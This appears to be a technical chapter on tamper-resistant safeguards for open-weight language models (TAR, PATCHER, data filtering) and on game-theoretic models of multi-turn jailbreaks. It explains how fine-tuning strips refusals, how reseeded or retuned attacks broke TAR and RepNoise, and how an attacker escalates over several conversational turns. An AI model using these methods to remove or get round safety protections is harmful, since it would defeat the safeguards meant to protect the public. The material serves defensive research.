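A developer that publishes a model's weights makes the clearest kind of commitment, because it can't recall the copies and attackers can see everything in them. Attackers can also fine-tune the model on their own examples until it stops refusing, which is a stronger move than writing a prompt.

Ordinary safety training hardly slows attackers who can fine-tune a model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, a 2026 paper on a defence called PATCHER, cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to make a model answer harmful requests. Filters don't help either, since anyone who runs the model can delete them. Only defences in the weights last, so researchers have tried to find weights that stay safe after an attacker has trained them further.

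### The problem to solve

Let $\theta$ be the released weights and $a(\theta)$ the weights that an attack $a$ turns them into. Let $H$ measure a model's harmful ability and $L$ its loss on ordinary tasks. If attackers can afford any fine-tuning run in the set $A_B$, those that cost at most $B$, the developer's problem is

$$\min_\theta\; H\big(a^*(\theta)\big) + \mu\, L(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad a^* \in \arg\max_{a \in A_B} H\big(a(\theta)\big)$$

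where $\mu$ is the weight on ordinary ability. Without the second term the developer could release random numbers, which are very hard to misuse. The problem is bilevel, and its inner part is unusually expensive, because each candidate attack is a whole training run.

Attackers usually want a model that still works. In symbols, the attacker's payoff in *Decoy Direction Optimization* is

$$u_A = A(\theta,a) - \lambda\,[\tau - U(\theta,a)]_+ - c(a)$$

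Here $A$ is the attack success rate, $U$ is the attacked model's general usefulness, $\tau$ is the usefulness the attacker needs, and $c$ is the cost of the attack. The bracket is zero unless $U$ is below $\tau$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, an attack that succeeds 80% of the time, costs 0.1 and leaves $U$ one point below $\tau$ is worth 0.2. An attack that succeeds 50% of the time at the same cost and does no damage to usefulness is worth 0.4, so the attacker prefers it. A developer that can't prevent attacks can therefore still gain by making them reduce the model's usefulness.

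### Self-destructing models

The idea of training against simulated fine-tuning comes from Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*. They wanted a model so costly to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker would rather start from scratch. They measured the attacker's advantage from having the released weights as

$$\max_{f} M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f} M\big(f(\theta^r, D_n)\big)$$

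where $f$ is a way of fine-tuning, $D_n$ is a set of $n$ training examples, $M$ is performance on the harmful task and $\theta^r$ is a randomly initialised model. If the difference is zero or less, the released weights don't reduce the amount of data the attacker needs.

Their experiment used a very small language model and a collection of professional biographies. The model was supposed to recognise a person's profession but be useless for recognising their gender. At each step of training, the program fine-tuned a copy of the model to recognise gender. It then adjusted the original weights so that the fine-tuned copy would do worse at recognising gender while the original stayed good at recognising professions.

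The simulated attacker took only 16 steps. The real test used up to 1,000 steps and 50 combinations of settings, but the attacked model still did about as well as one that had started from random weights. Removing information about gender from the weights without simulating any fine-tuning had no visible effect as a defence.

Henderson and colleagues also had to stop the defender from exploiting a weak simulated attacker. When a task had only two possible answers, the defender could score well by making the copy always give the wrong one, but a real attacker would reverse the answers. They let the simulated attacker recalibrate its outputs before the program scored them.

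The experiment covered one pair of tasks. The method also requires the developer to name the harmful task in advance and collect data on it.

### Tamper-resistance training, step by step

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, brought the approach to chatbots with billions of weights. Their method, TAR, starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, this safeguard trains the model to turn its internal signals into noise when it reads text on the subject. TAR then repeats the following steps, 750 times in the main experiments:

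1. The program draws an attack from a training set of attacks, which differ in the data they use.
2. It copies the model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as the attacker would.
3. It measures a *tamper-resistance loss* on the copy, at several points along the attack. This loss is low if the attacked model is still useless for the harmful purpose.
4. It measures a *retain loss* on the original model, which is low if the model still predicts ordinary text well and its internal signals stay close to those it had before TAR.
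5. It updates the original weights to reduce a weighted sum of the two losses, and discards the copy.

The objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim A_{\text{train}}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The training objective averages over sampled attacks, whereas the developer faces a real attacker who picks the attack that works best.

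Tamirisa and colleagues tried the obvious tamper-resistance loss, which is the attacker's loss with the sign reversed. The defender learned to make the attacker's loss rise sharply in the first few steps, but the attacker then quickly recovered. For dangerous knowledge, they instead rewarded high *entropy* after the attack, meaning that the model spreads its predictions evenly over all possible next words. With this change, the attacker made no progress throughout the simulated run.

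Step 5 needs a gradient, and here TAR takes a shortcut. Write the attacked weights as $\theta' = \theta + \delta(\theta)$, where $\delta$ is the total change the attacker makes. The exact gradient is

$$\left(I + \frac{d\delta}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla L_{\text{TR}}(\theta')$$

TAR drops $d\delta/d\theta$, the part of the leader's gradient that describes how the attacker's response changes with the defence. It computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original weights. This *first-order* approximation avoids differentiating through 64 training steps on a model with 8 billion weights.

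As a toy example, suppose the attacker's loss is quadratic, and each attack step removes 10% of the remaining distance to the minimum along one direction and 0.1% along another. After 64 steps, only about 0.1% of a change the defender made in the first direction survives, compared with 94% of a change in the second. The exact gradient weights each direction by its survival rate, so it points almost entirely along the second. The shortcut omits this weighting, so part of the defender's update is wasted on changes the attacker will undo.

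After 1,000 steps, even the second change has shrunk to 37% of its original size. If the loss is bowl-shaped, the attacker's training eventually succeeds from any starting point. Tamper resistance therefore depends on finding weights from which that training gets stuck or goes astray.

### The original results

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama 3 8B and tested it with multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge that a weapons project would need, though they aren't dangerous themselves. Random guessing would score 25%. The table shows average accuracy across 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of 500 steps. The last column gives accuracy on ordinary subjects before and after the defence.

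| Subject | No defence | Best rival method, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | Ordinary subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

The defence held well beyond the 64 attack steps simulated in training, but the model's score on ordinary subjects fell by about 11 points. Training against longer simulated attacks also made the defence last longer in tests with 8 to 64 inner steps. Honest users could still fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning the biology model on economics texts raised its economics score by 5 points and its score on dangerous biology by only 2.

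TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR version and 72.5% against the original model. Refusals may be harder to protect because a model that refuses weapons questions still contains the information needed to answer them, so the attacker only has to stop it from refusing.

One experiment shows how much the defence depends on which attacks the program samples. An early version of TAR left out a kind of attack that later broke it, bringing accuracy on dangerous biology up to 58.7%. When the program included a 64-step version of that attack in training, the 500-step versions reached only 29.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them, though this works only for weaknesses found before release.

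### When the attack settings changed

The first published version of the TAR paper claimed that the method could withstand up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested that claim by repeating the original attacks with small changes.

The first retest changed only the random order of the training data, running three of the original 1,000-step attacks five times each. The original paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third reached about 45% on the biology questions. In the new runs, the best of the five exceeded 60% for every attack, close to the undefended model's score. The originally reported figures fell within the range of the new results, so they were real outcomes, but an attacker could get a higher score just by rerunning the attack with the data in a different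 order.

Another defence, RepNoise, had the same weakness. Its designers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples. But at two of the attack settings that Qi and colleagues repeated, the worst of five runs left the model about as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack. Attacks on both defences became more reliable when they switched to widely used training software, and minor changes of settings made the attacks on TAR more reliable still.

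A software fault partly explains the first result. Tamirisa and colleagues later found that a data-loading tool had been overriding their random seeds, so they had tested the defence only against attacks that used data orders from training. After correcting this, they found that TAR held consistently for 500 steps, but its results varied at 1,000. The figures in the table come from the corrected version.

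Those figures are averages over three runs of each attack, but the best run matters more to an attacker. If a single run succeeds 30% of the time, at least one of five succeeds 83% of the time. Once one run works, the attacker can publish the stripped model, and others can download it without running the attack themselves.

Qi and colleagues also found damage that TAR's original tests had missed. Those tests had used mainly multiple-choice questions to measure ordinary knowledge. When the model had to write out its answers, it often produced nonsense, even in reply to questions such as "What is microbiology?" Its score fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on school arithmetic problems and from 54.7% to 21.1% on programming problems. It also answered more harmful requests than the original model did. On one collection, the share it answered rose from 4.3% to 18.8%.

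Their account of how TAR worked helps explain why it was fragile. In the attacks that failed, the attacker's first few updates were enormous and apparently wrecked the model. Attacks that stayed stable through those steps recovered the knowledge. TAR therefore worked partly by disrupting a particular way of training, rather than by removing the knowledge the attacker wanted.

Qi and colleagues suggest that developers limit their claims, as manufacturers of safes do. One rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim for a model would specify how many fine-tuning steps it withstands, over what range of settings and in how many attempts. The field is still far from such a standard. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit that runs nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, was built because studies used different attacks, assumptions and measures,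 which made their results hard to compare.

### Simulating longer attacks

If TAR fails because its simulated attacks are too short, the simple remedy is to lengthen them, but this quickly requires too much compute because TAR starts a new simulated attack before every update of the defender.

PATCHER gets round this by reusing each attack. It fine-tunes a copy of the model for many steps and records the total change in its weights, $\delta$. It then updates the defender $k$ times, and each update reduces

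$$\alpha\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the model's loss on safe replies. The first term asks the model to stay safe when the program adds the attacker's change to its weights, and the second asks it to be safe as released. After $k$ updates the program simulates a new attack. By then $\delta$ is slightly out of date, so PATCHER accepts a somewhat stale attacker in exchange for a stronger one.

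The paper proves a limit on the resulting error in the defender's gradient. Suppose the simulated attack lasts $T_{\text{train}}$ steps and the real one $T_{\text{test}}$, both with step size $\eta$. If the program simulates a new attack for each update, the relative error is at most about

$$\eta\,\big(M_-\,T_{\text{test}} + M_+\,G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})\big)$$

where $M_-$ and $M_+$ limit how sharply the two sides' losses curve, and $G$ limits the size of the attacker's gradient relative to the defender's. Reusing $\delta$ for $k$ updates adds only about $\eta^2 M_- M_+ T k$ when the two attacks have the same length $T$.

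Let $M_-$, $M_+$ and $G$ all equal 1 and let $\eta$ be 0.001. Against a 500-step attack, the upper limit on the error is 0.94 if the simulation stops after 64 steps and 0.5 if it runs to the end. That 0.5 comes from the first-order shortcut, so a longer simulation doesn't reduce it. Against a 1,000-step attack simulated in full, the limit reaches 1, beyond which the theory no longer guarantees that an update helps. Reusing an attack for ten updates adds only 0.005 in the 500-step case. The real errors may be much smaller than these limits, but the limits suggest that for long attacks the shortcut matters more than the staleness from reusing attacks.

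In the main tests, attackers fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5 1.5B on one of three harmful datasets. The table shows how often the attacked models gave harmful answers on one benchmark.

| Attacker's data | Ordinary safety fine-tuning | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 56.0% | 91.2% | 18.2% |
| Second dataset | 70.4% | 92.1% | 37.1% |
| Third dataset | 76.1% | 97.0% | 71.4% |

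PATCHER did best in every case, but its advantage almost disappeared on the third dataset. The paper's headline claim, a 67.5% reduction compared with the second-best method, comes from the first dataset, where the second-best method was ordinary fine-tuning with no simulated attacker.

TAR performed worse than ordinary fine-tuning throughout. However, the original TAR paper had reported only modest gains on refusals, and a different team ran this comparison on a much smaller model, so it is weak evidence about how TAR performs on dangerous knowledge.

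### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can also keep a model from ever learning what an attacker wants from it, which doesn't require simulating an attacker. The attacker then can't recover that knowledge with a little fine-tuning and has to teach it to the model from the beginning.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models of 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A keyword list flagged documents that might contain dangerous biology. The stricter version of the filter discarded all of them, about 8% of the main training data. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the last phase of training and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated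 subjects.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. Defences added after training failed more than ten times sooner. Even harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal signals on harmful subjects, but after the same fine-tuning the filtered models still lacked the biology knowledge. The comparison leaves out TAR, the best-known method that simulates attackers, because O'Brien and colleagues considered it resource-intensive and delicate, and earlier work had found it weak.

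The attack budget looks smaller in hours than in steps. The fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which many attackers could afford several times over, while the filtering took a day and a half on 80 GPUs. The attacker's main obstacle is getting the text to train on. A fraudster or a curious user is unlikely to have a large, well-chosen collection of technical biology, but a state laboratory may already have one.

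Models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. Circuit breaking made this harder, and the two defences together held up better than either alone against several kinds of attack. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such an attacker could often read the same material himself, so the model may not help him much. They also tried adding false biology to the training data and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

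Filtering works only for harms that depend on specialised knowledge. It does little to prevent phishing, for example, because a model that can write a polite business letter already has most of the ability needed to write a phishing email. Developers also can't use filtering to protect a model that has already been trained, but they can apply TAR or PATCHER to it.

### What the failures count against

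Most of the failures come from the weakness of the simulated attacker rather than from the Stackelberg model. A real attacker can take thousands of fine-tuning steps where TAR's simulated attacker took 64, choose settings never sampled in training, and keep the best of several runs. The model predicts that a leader who prepares for a weak follower will do badly against a strong one. It also predicts that the defence will last longer when the simulated attacker gets more steps, as Tamirisa and colleagues found. The model would be in doubt if defenders trained against much better simulated attackers did no better than defenders trained against none.

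Poor results from TAR could also mean that no weights solve the problem, in which case a better algorithm wouldn't help. The filtered models are evidence against this explanation, at least for specialised knowledge. They show that a developer can release weights that still lack that knowledge after long attacks and remain useful for other things. Nobody has produced a comparable example for refusals.

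A second group of failures comes from listing too few moves for the attacker. TAR's threat model includes only fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete test, because people who run a model on their own computers can manipulate its prompts or internal signals with far fewer resources. The developer still moves first in that case, but it has chosen its defence for a game that omits these attacks.

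The model needs a more serious correction because it has only one leader. As Henderson and colleagues note, access restrictions fail if an equally capable model is freely available elsewhere, and the same is true of tamper resistance. An attacker's cost is

$$\min\,(c_{\text{break}},\; c_{\text{other}},\; c_{\text{scratch}})$$

for breaking this model's safeguard, using another model or training a new one. If breaking the safeguard costs 1,000 GPU-hours and stripping a rival model costs 1, the safeguard raises the attacker's cost by nothing. It starts to deter attackers only if other developers protect their models too, or if this model is well ahead of the alternatives.

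The budget $B$ is also harder to set than in a game played once. A released model faces every attacker who ever downloads it, including future attackers with cheaper computers and better methods. Tamirisa and colleagues concede that attackers can eventually bypass tamper resistance, and that a broken safeguard stays broken. The developer therefore has to choose a $B$ that covers the whole period in which the model's dangerous abilities will matter. If no weights are safe enough at that budget, the developer's best commitment may be to keep the weights private.

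## Conversations of several turns as games

Most of the training schemes described so far stop after one prompt and one reply, but an attacker can keep talking to a chatbot. He can begin with a harmless question and lead up to the harmful one, using each reply to help decide what to try next. Game theorists describe contests like this with a tree of moves.

### Working backwards through a tree

An *extensive-form game* is a tree in which each point belongs to the player who moves there, and the branches leaving it are that player's options. The *history* at a point is the list of moves that led to it, which in a chat is the conversation so far. Every path through the tree ends with a payoff for each player. A strategy specifies a move for every history at which the player might act, including histories that never come up.

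Suppose a conversation has three turns. The attacker can make his harmful request outright, which works 5% of the time and ends the conversation, or he can open with a harmless-looking question on the same subject. The model then refuses or gives a partial answer that leaves out anything dangerous. In the third turn, the attacker either stops or asks for the dangerous details. This follow-up works 60% of the time after a partial answer, because it can build on what the model has already written, but only 10% of the time after a refusal. A jailbreak gives the attacker a payoff of 1 and the developer a payoff of −1. A partial answer adds 0.2 to the developer's payoff, because a model that gives such answers is more useful.

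| Model's reply | Attacker, if he follows up | Developer, if he follows up | Developer, if he stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial answer | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

*Backward induction* solves the game from the last turn to the first. In the third turn, the attacker gains by following up, whatever the model has replied. In the second, a partial answer would therefore give the model −0.4 and a refusal −0.1, so it refuses. In the first, the attacker expects 0.1 from the harmless-looking question and 0.05 from the outright request, so he starts with the question. A model that looked only at the current turn would give the partial answer, because its payoff in that turn is 0.2, compared with 0 for refusing.

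The result is a *subgame perfect equilibrium*. A subgame is the rest of the game from some history onwards, and the players' strategies must be best responses to each other in every subgame, even those they never reach. This rules out empty threats, which a player would not carry out. Conitzer notes in the lecture slides *Extensive-form games* that ties can leave the outcome undetermined, because backward induction doesn't specify what an indifferent player will do.

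### A Stackelberg game in every round

Han and Zhu model jailbreaking as a game of several turns. The attacker writes the first prompt. In each round after that, the defender accepts the request, rejects it or redirects the attacker to something safer, and the attacker then writes the next prompt. Both sides see the whole conversation. The game ends in a jailbreak, a blocked request or a safe exchange, and only a jailbreak gives either side a payoff other than 0.

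In round $t$, the defender's equilibrium reply is

$$a_t^* \in \arg\max_a\; v_D\big(h_{t-1},\, a,\, BR(a)\big)$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the conversation before the round, $BR(a)$ is the attacker's best next prompt after reply $a$, and $v_D$ is the defender's payoff if both sides play optimally from then on. If the two strategies satisfy this after every history, Han and Zhu call them a *subgame-perfect Stackelberg equilibrium*. They assume that the attacker always has a single best prompt. With payoffs of only 0 and 1 he will usually have many, but it doesn't matter which he picks, because prompts that give him the same payoff also give the defender the same payoff.

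These payoffs don't include helpfulness, so refusing everything is an optimal strategy. Redirecting is just as good, because a defender that plays well will reject the follow-up.

Han and Zhu nevertheless use redirection to show why a defender must look ahead. In their example, a model answers a suspicious role-play request with a safer suggestion, the attacker builds on the suggestion, and the model then gives a harmful answer. This can happen only if the model makes a mistake later, and their equilibrium defender never makes one. The three-turn conversation above allows for such mistakes by giving the follow-up a 60% chance of working, which is why the partial answer is a bad move there.

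Calling the defender the leader does not change the solution either. Han and Zhu pair each reply with the next prompt. If they paired each prompt with the reply that follows, as Wen and colleagues do for single exchanges, the attacker would be the leader and backward induction would give the same moves. A developer that fixes a policy before release is a leader in a stronger sense, because it can commit the model to replies that would not be optimal at the point when the model has to give them.

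### Local equilibrium and the Purple Agent

Nobody can search every possible conversation, so Han and Zhu also define a local condition. Let $v_A(h)$ be 1 if the conversation $h$ has produced a jailbreak and 0 if it hasn't, and let $\bar v_A(h)$ be the average success of nearby variations that the attacker might try. The conversation is in a *local equilibrium* with tolerance $\varepsilon$ if it hasn't produced a jailbreak and

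$$\bar v_A(h) \le v_A(h) + \varepsilon$$

They distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | Current prompt | Nearby variations |
|---|---|---|
| Defender error | Succeeds | Any result |
| Fragile safety | Fails | Many succeed |
| Local equilibrium | Fails | Almost none succeed |

Suppose the current prompt fails but 12 of 20 nearby variations would succeed. Their average success rate is 0.6, so the model is safe only by luck. If only one of the 20 would succeed, the average is 0.05, which counts as a local equilibrium under a tolerance of 0.05. But an attacker can try all 20 until one works. An ordinary equilibrium condition would use the best variation instead of the average, and this conversation would fail it.

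Their defence, the Purple Agent, tries to bring conversations into the third regime by simulating an attacker. Using a method from robot motion planning, the simulation grows a tree of prompts from a harmless starting point and uses the model's replies to decide which branches to extend. The Purple Agent stores each prompt that jailbreaks the model, whether a user sent it or the simulation produced it. It then rejects any new prompt that is very close in meaning to a stored one.

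Han and Zhu tested this on DeepSeek-V3 with two automated attackers. One explored evenly, while the other, which they call reward-guided, simulated several continuations and concentrated on those that produced the most jailbreaks. The table gives the average number of jailbreaks over five runs.

| Prompts allowed | Even search, no defence | Even search, Purple Agent | Guided search, no defence | Guided search, Purple Agent |
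|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.6 | 4.2 | 17.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 34.8 | 7.2 | 46.4 | 17.7 |
| 200 | 54.4 | 13.3 | 79.0 | 39.4 |

The defence cut the even search's jailbreaks by roughly three quarters at every budget. Against the guided search, the reduction shrank from 71% with 50 prompts to 50% with 200, so the defence was less effective against a better attacker with a larger budget. On other models, when the guided search had 100 prompts, the average fell from 31.0 to 18.0 for Qwen-Plus, from 36.0 to 23.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 33.8 to 27.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. The drop for Llama is about as large as the typical variation between runs.

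The only baseline is the undefended model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the Purple Agent is better than other defences. Han and Zhu conclude from the small number of blocked prompts that ordinary users would lose little, but they don't report how many harmless requests the agent blocks. Neither attacker was designed to get round the blocking rule, and Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they tested with attacks designed to get round them. An attacker may need only one success, and even the best result in the table averages more than four successes.

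The blocking rule may also miss what makes a conversation dangerous because, as published, it compares the new prompt with stored prompts and leaves out the messages in between. A short follow-up, such as a request for more detail, can be harmless or harmful depending on the conversation.

### When the model doesn't know who is asking

Han and Zhu assume that both sides know the full state of the game. But while both can read the conversation, the model can't see the user's intent. To represent this, the game tree should begin with a chance move that decides whether the user is a nurse or a poisoner. If the nurse and the poisoner would write the same words, the model can't tell which branch it is on. Game theorists call a set of histories that a player can't tell apart an *information set*.

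Backward induction no longer works on each history separately, because the model must give the same reply to the nurse and the poisoner, and the best reply depends on what attackers did earlier in the conversation.

A conversation can give the model evidence about intent that a single prompt can't. Suppose 10% of those who ask an opening question are attackers. All the attackers go on to ask for a dangerous detail, as do 20% of the harmless users. Among people who ask for the detail, the share of attackers is

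$$\frac{0.1 \times 1}{0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 36\%$$

A model that treats the follow-up as part of the conversation should therefore be more careful than one that still uses 10%. But if it starts refusing, some attackers may give up or split their questions between conversations, and the 36% will no longer be right.

### When to commit to a policy for the whole conversation

A developer could let the model choose the best reply at each turn, looking ahead to the end of the conversation, or it could fix a policy for the whole conversation in advance. In a finite zero-sum game with perfect information, fixing the policy in advance gives the developer no advantage. Backward induction shows that the game has a value $v$ and that the attacker has a strategy that holds the developer's payoff to at most $v$ against any policy, including one fixed in advance.

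With general-sum payoffs, commitment can make a very large difference. The next game takes its payoffs from an example in Letchford's *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games* (2013). An attacker has received a partial answer that gives him most of what he wants. He can stop there or press for the rest and get it. If he presses, the developer can either do nothing or review the conversation and close his account.

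| Outcome | Developer | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| He stops | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| He presses and the developer lets it pass | 0.1 | 1 |
| He presses and the developer closes his account | 0 | 0.4 |

Once the attacker has pressed, the damage is done, and a review would only lower the developer's payoff from 0.1 to 0. By backward induction, the developer lets it pass, so the attacker presses and the developer gets 0.1. If the developer commits to closing the account, the attacker stops, because he gets 0.9 by stopping and 0.4 by pressing. The developer then gets 0.9 without having to close the account. Letchford writes the payoffs as $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ instead of 0.9 and 0.1. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the ratio of the first to the second grows without limit.

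Here the developer needs a threat that subgame perfection rules out as empty, and commitment makes it credible. The policy has to cover the whole conversation because a threat about a late turn affects play at an earlier one.

Sometimes the developer also needs to randomise. In another of Letchford's examples, the follower can leave at the start, which we can read as an attacker taking his question to a rival model. He then gets 0.4 and the developer gets 0. If he stays and the model answers, he gets 0.9 and the developer gets 0.2. If he stays and the model refuses, he gets 0 and the developer gets 1, perhaps because it has wasted his time and learned from the attempt. The developer gets 0 if the model is certain to refuse, because the attacker leaves, and 0.2 if it is certain to answer. If the developer commits to having the model refuse half the time, the attacker expects 0.45 and stays,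 and the developer expects 0.6.

Hidden intent creates a similar problem. In the lethal-dose game, suppose that an attacker's cost of 1 comes from writing the messages that lead up to the critical question. A policy of refusing that question 76% of the time makes the effort not worthwhile for attackers, so only harmless users reach it. But if the model can depart from this policy once the question is asked, it will answer all of these users, and attackers who expect this will start conversations too.

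In a zero-sum game with hidden intent, the minimax theorem still applies if both sides remember the whole conversation, so committing to a strategy first is no better than equilibrium play. But the equilibrium may require randomized replies, as in the game with two disguises.

### How hard it is to find the best commitment

In *Computing optimal strategies to commit to in extensive-form games*, Letchford and Conitzer (2010) studied which game trees allow a computer to find the leader's best commitment efficiently. Letchford's thesis gives the details. With two players, perfect information and no chance moves, a program can find the best mixed commitment in time at most proportional to $nm^2$, where $m$ is the number of endings and $n$ is the number of points where a player moves.

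The algorithm goes through the tree twice:

1. Working up from the endings, it finds every outcome that the leader could bring about from each point. Where the leader moves, it can choose any outcome available further down, or a mixture of two. Where the follower moves, an outcome is available only if the leader can make each alternative no better for the follower, by threatening the worst it can do to him there.
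2. At the top, the program picks the available outcome that is best for the leader. It then works back down and records the moves and threats that lead to it.

In the example with the partial answer, the developer's harshest threat leaves the attacker with a payoff of 0.4 if he keeps pressing. He gets 0.9 if he stops, so the developer can use that threat to get him to stop.

The problem becomes much harder when the game includes features of real conversations. The table covers games with two players.

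| Type of game | Best pure commitment | Best mixed commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect information, no chance moves | Efficient | Efficient |
| The same, but different histories can lead to the same position | Efficient | NP-hard |
| Chance moves | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Hidden information | NP-hard | NP-hard |

A chatbot that loses the start of a long conversation belongs in the second row, since it has to treat different histories alike. The last row holds even if only the leader lacks information, as when the user's intent is hidden from the model. Such a conversation also starts with a chance move.

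For chance moves, the proof uses the knapsack problem, in which a hiker chooses the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. The follower first decides whether to enter the game, and chance then selects one of several situations. In each, the leader can use a threat to force a concession from the follower. The leader's gain from the concession corresponds to an item's value, and the follower's loss to its weight. If the leader threatens in too many situations, the follower stays out. Choosing the best set of threats is therefore as hard as solving the knapsack problem.

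Bosansky, Brânzei and colleagues (2015) give further exact and approximate algorithms and more hardness results. But for language models, the size of the tree is an obstacle even in the easy cases. If the attacker had only ten prompts to choose from and the model only three replies, a five-round conversation could go in $30^5$ ways, or about 24 million. The bound $nm^2$ would exceed $10^{21}$.

### Training on whole conversations

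Training can avoid the full game tree by treating each language model as a single strategy. A trained model can respond to any conversation history, so choosing a model means choosing a policy for the whole conversation. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*. They called their formulation the Red Teaming Game and believed it was the first game-theoretic treatment of automated attacks on language models.

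Each conversation has three rounds. The first prompt comes from a collection of prompts written by people, and an attacker model writes the next two. After each reply, a scoring model rates how harmful the exchange was. The attacker's reward is this score plus a bonus for variety, and the defender's reward is the negative of the attacker's, so the game is zero-sum. Training keeps a population of models on each side:

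1. The program chooses probabilities for the models in each population.
2. It trains a new attacker against defenders drawn with those probabilities, and a new defender against attackers drawn in the same way.
3. It adds both to the populations and plays the models against each other to fill in a table of average scores.
4. It solves the table as a simultaneous zero-sum game. The equilibrium gives the probabilities for the next iteration.

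ARLAS also trains its defender against old attackers, but it draws them at random instead of using the equilibrium to decide how often each one appears.

Ma and colleagues measured how far the populations were from equilibrium by adding up what each side could gain from switching to a best response. This sum, called *exploitability*, fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 iterations. It includes only the weaknesses that the best responses exploit, so it might have been larger with a stronger attacker.

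Attack success in the first round fell from 52% to 1%, although the prompts in that round came from the training set. In later rounds, against the attacker trained alongside the defender, it ended at about 10%. The last attackers succeeded about 70% of the time against the untrained defender, compared with 40% for the first attackers. Over a conversation, high success rates tended to rise from one round to the next, while low rates tended to fall.

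The experiments also show that good results against a fixed opponent can be misleading. Positive scores mean harmful answers. A defender trained against a fixed attacker scored −9.65 when tested against a fixed attacker, but +7.43 against an attacker from the population. Similarly, an attacker trained against a fixed defender scored +10.02 against a fixed defender, but −6.90 against a defender from the population.

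Ma and colleagues then varied the length of the training conversations from one round to five while keeping the number of dialogues constant. Models trained on three or more rounds balanced safety and helpfulness better than those trained on one or two. This is some evidence for training on longer conversations, but the experiment used a model with only 3 billion weights, and the same scoring model both guided the training and measured attack success.

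Their reward may also fail to teach the model to look ahead. A player's payoff in the formal game is the sum over all rounds, but in the training they describe, each message is rewarded with the current round's score. In the three-turn conversation at the start of this section, the partial answer would earn 0.2 despite the 60% chance that a jailbreak follows. To discourage such answers, the program would have to count the later harm against the earlier reply as well.
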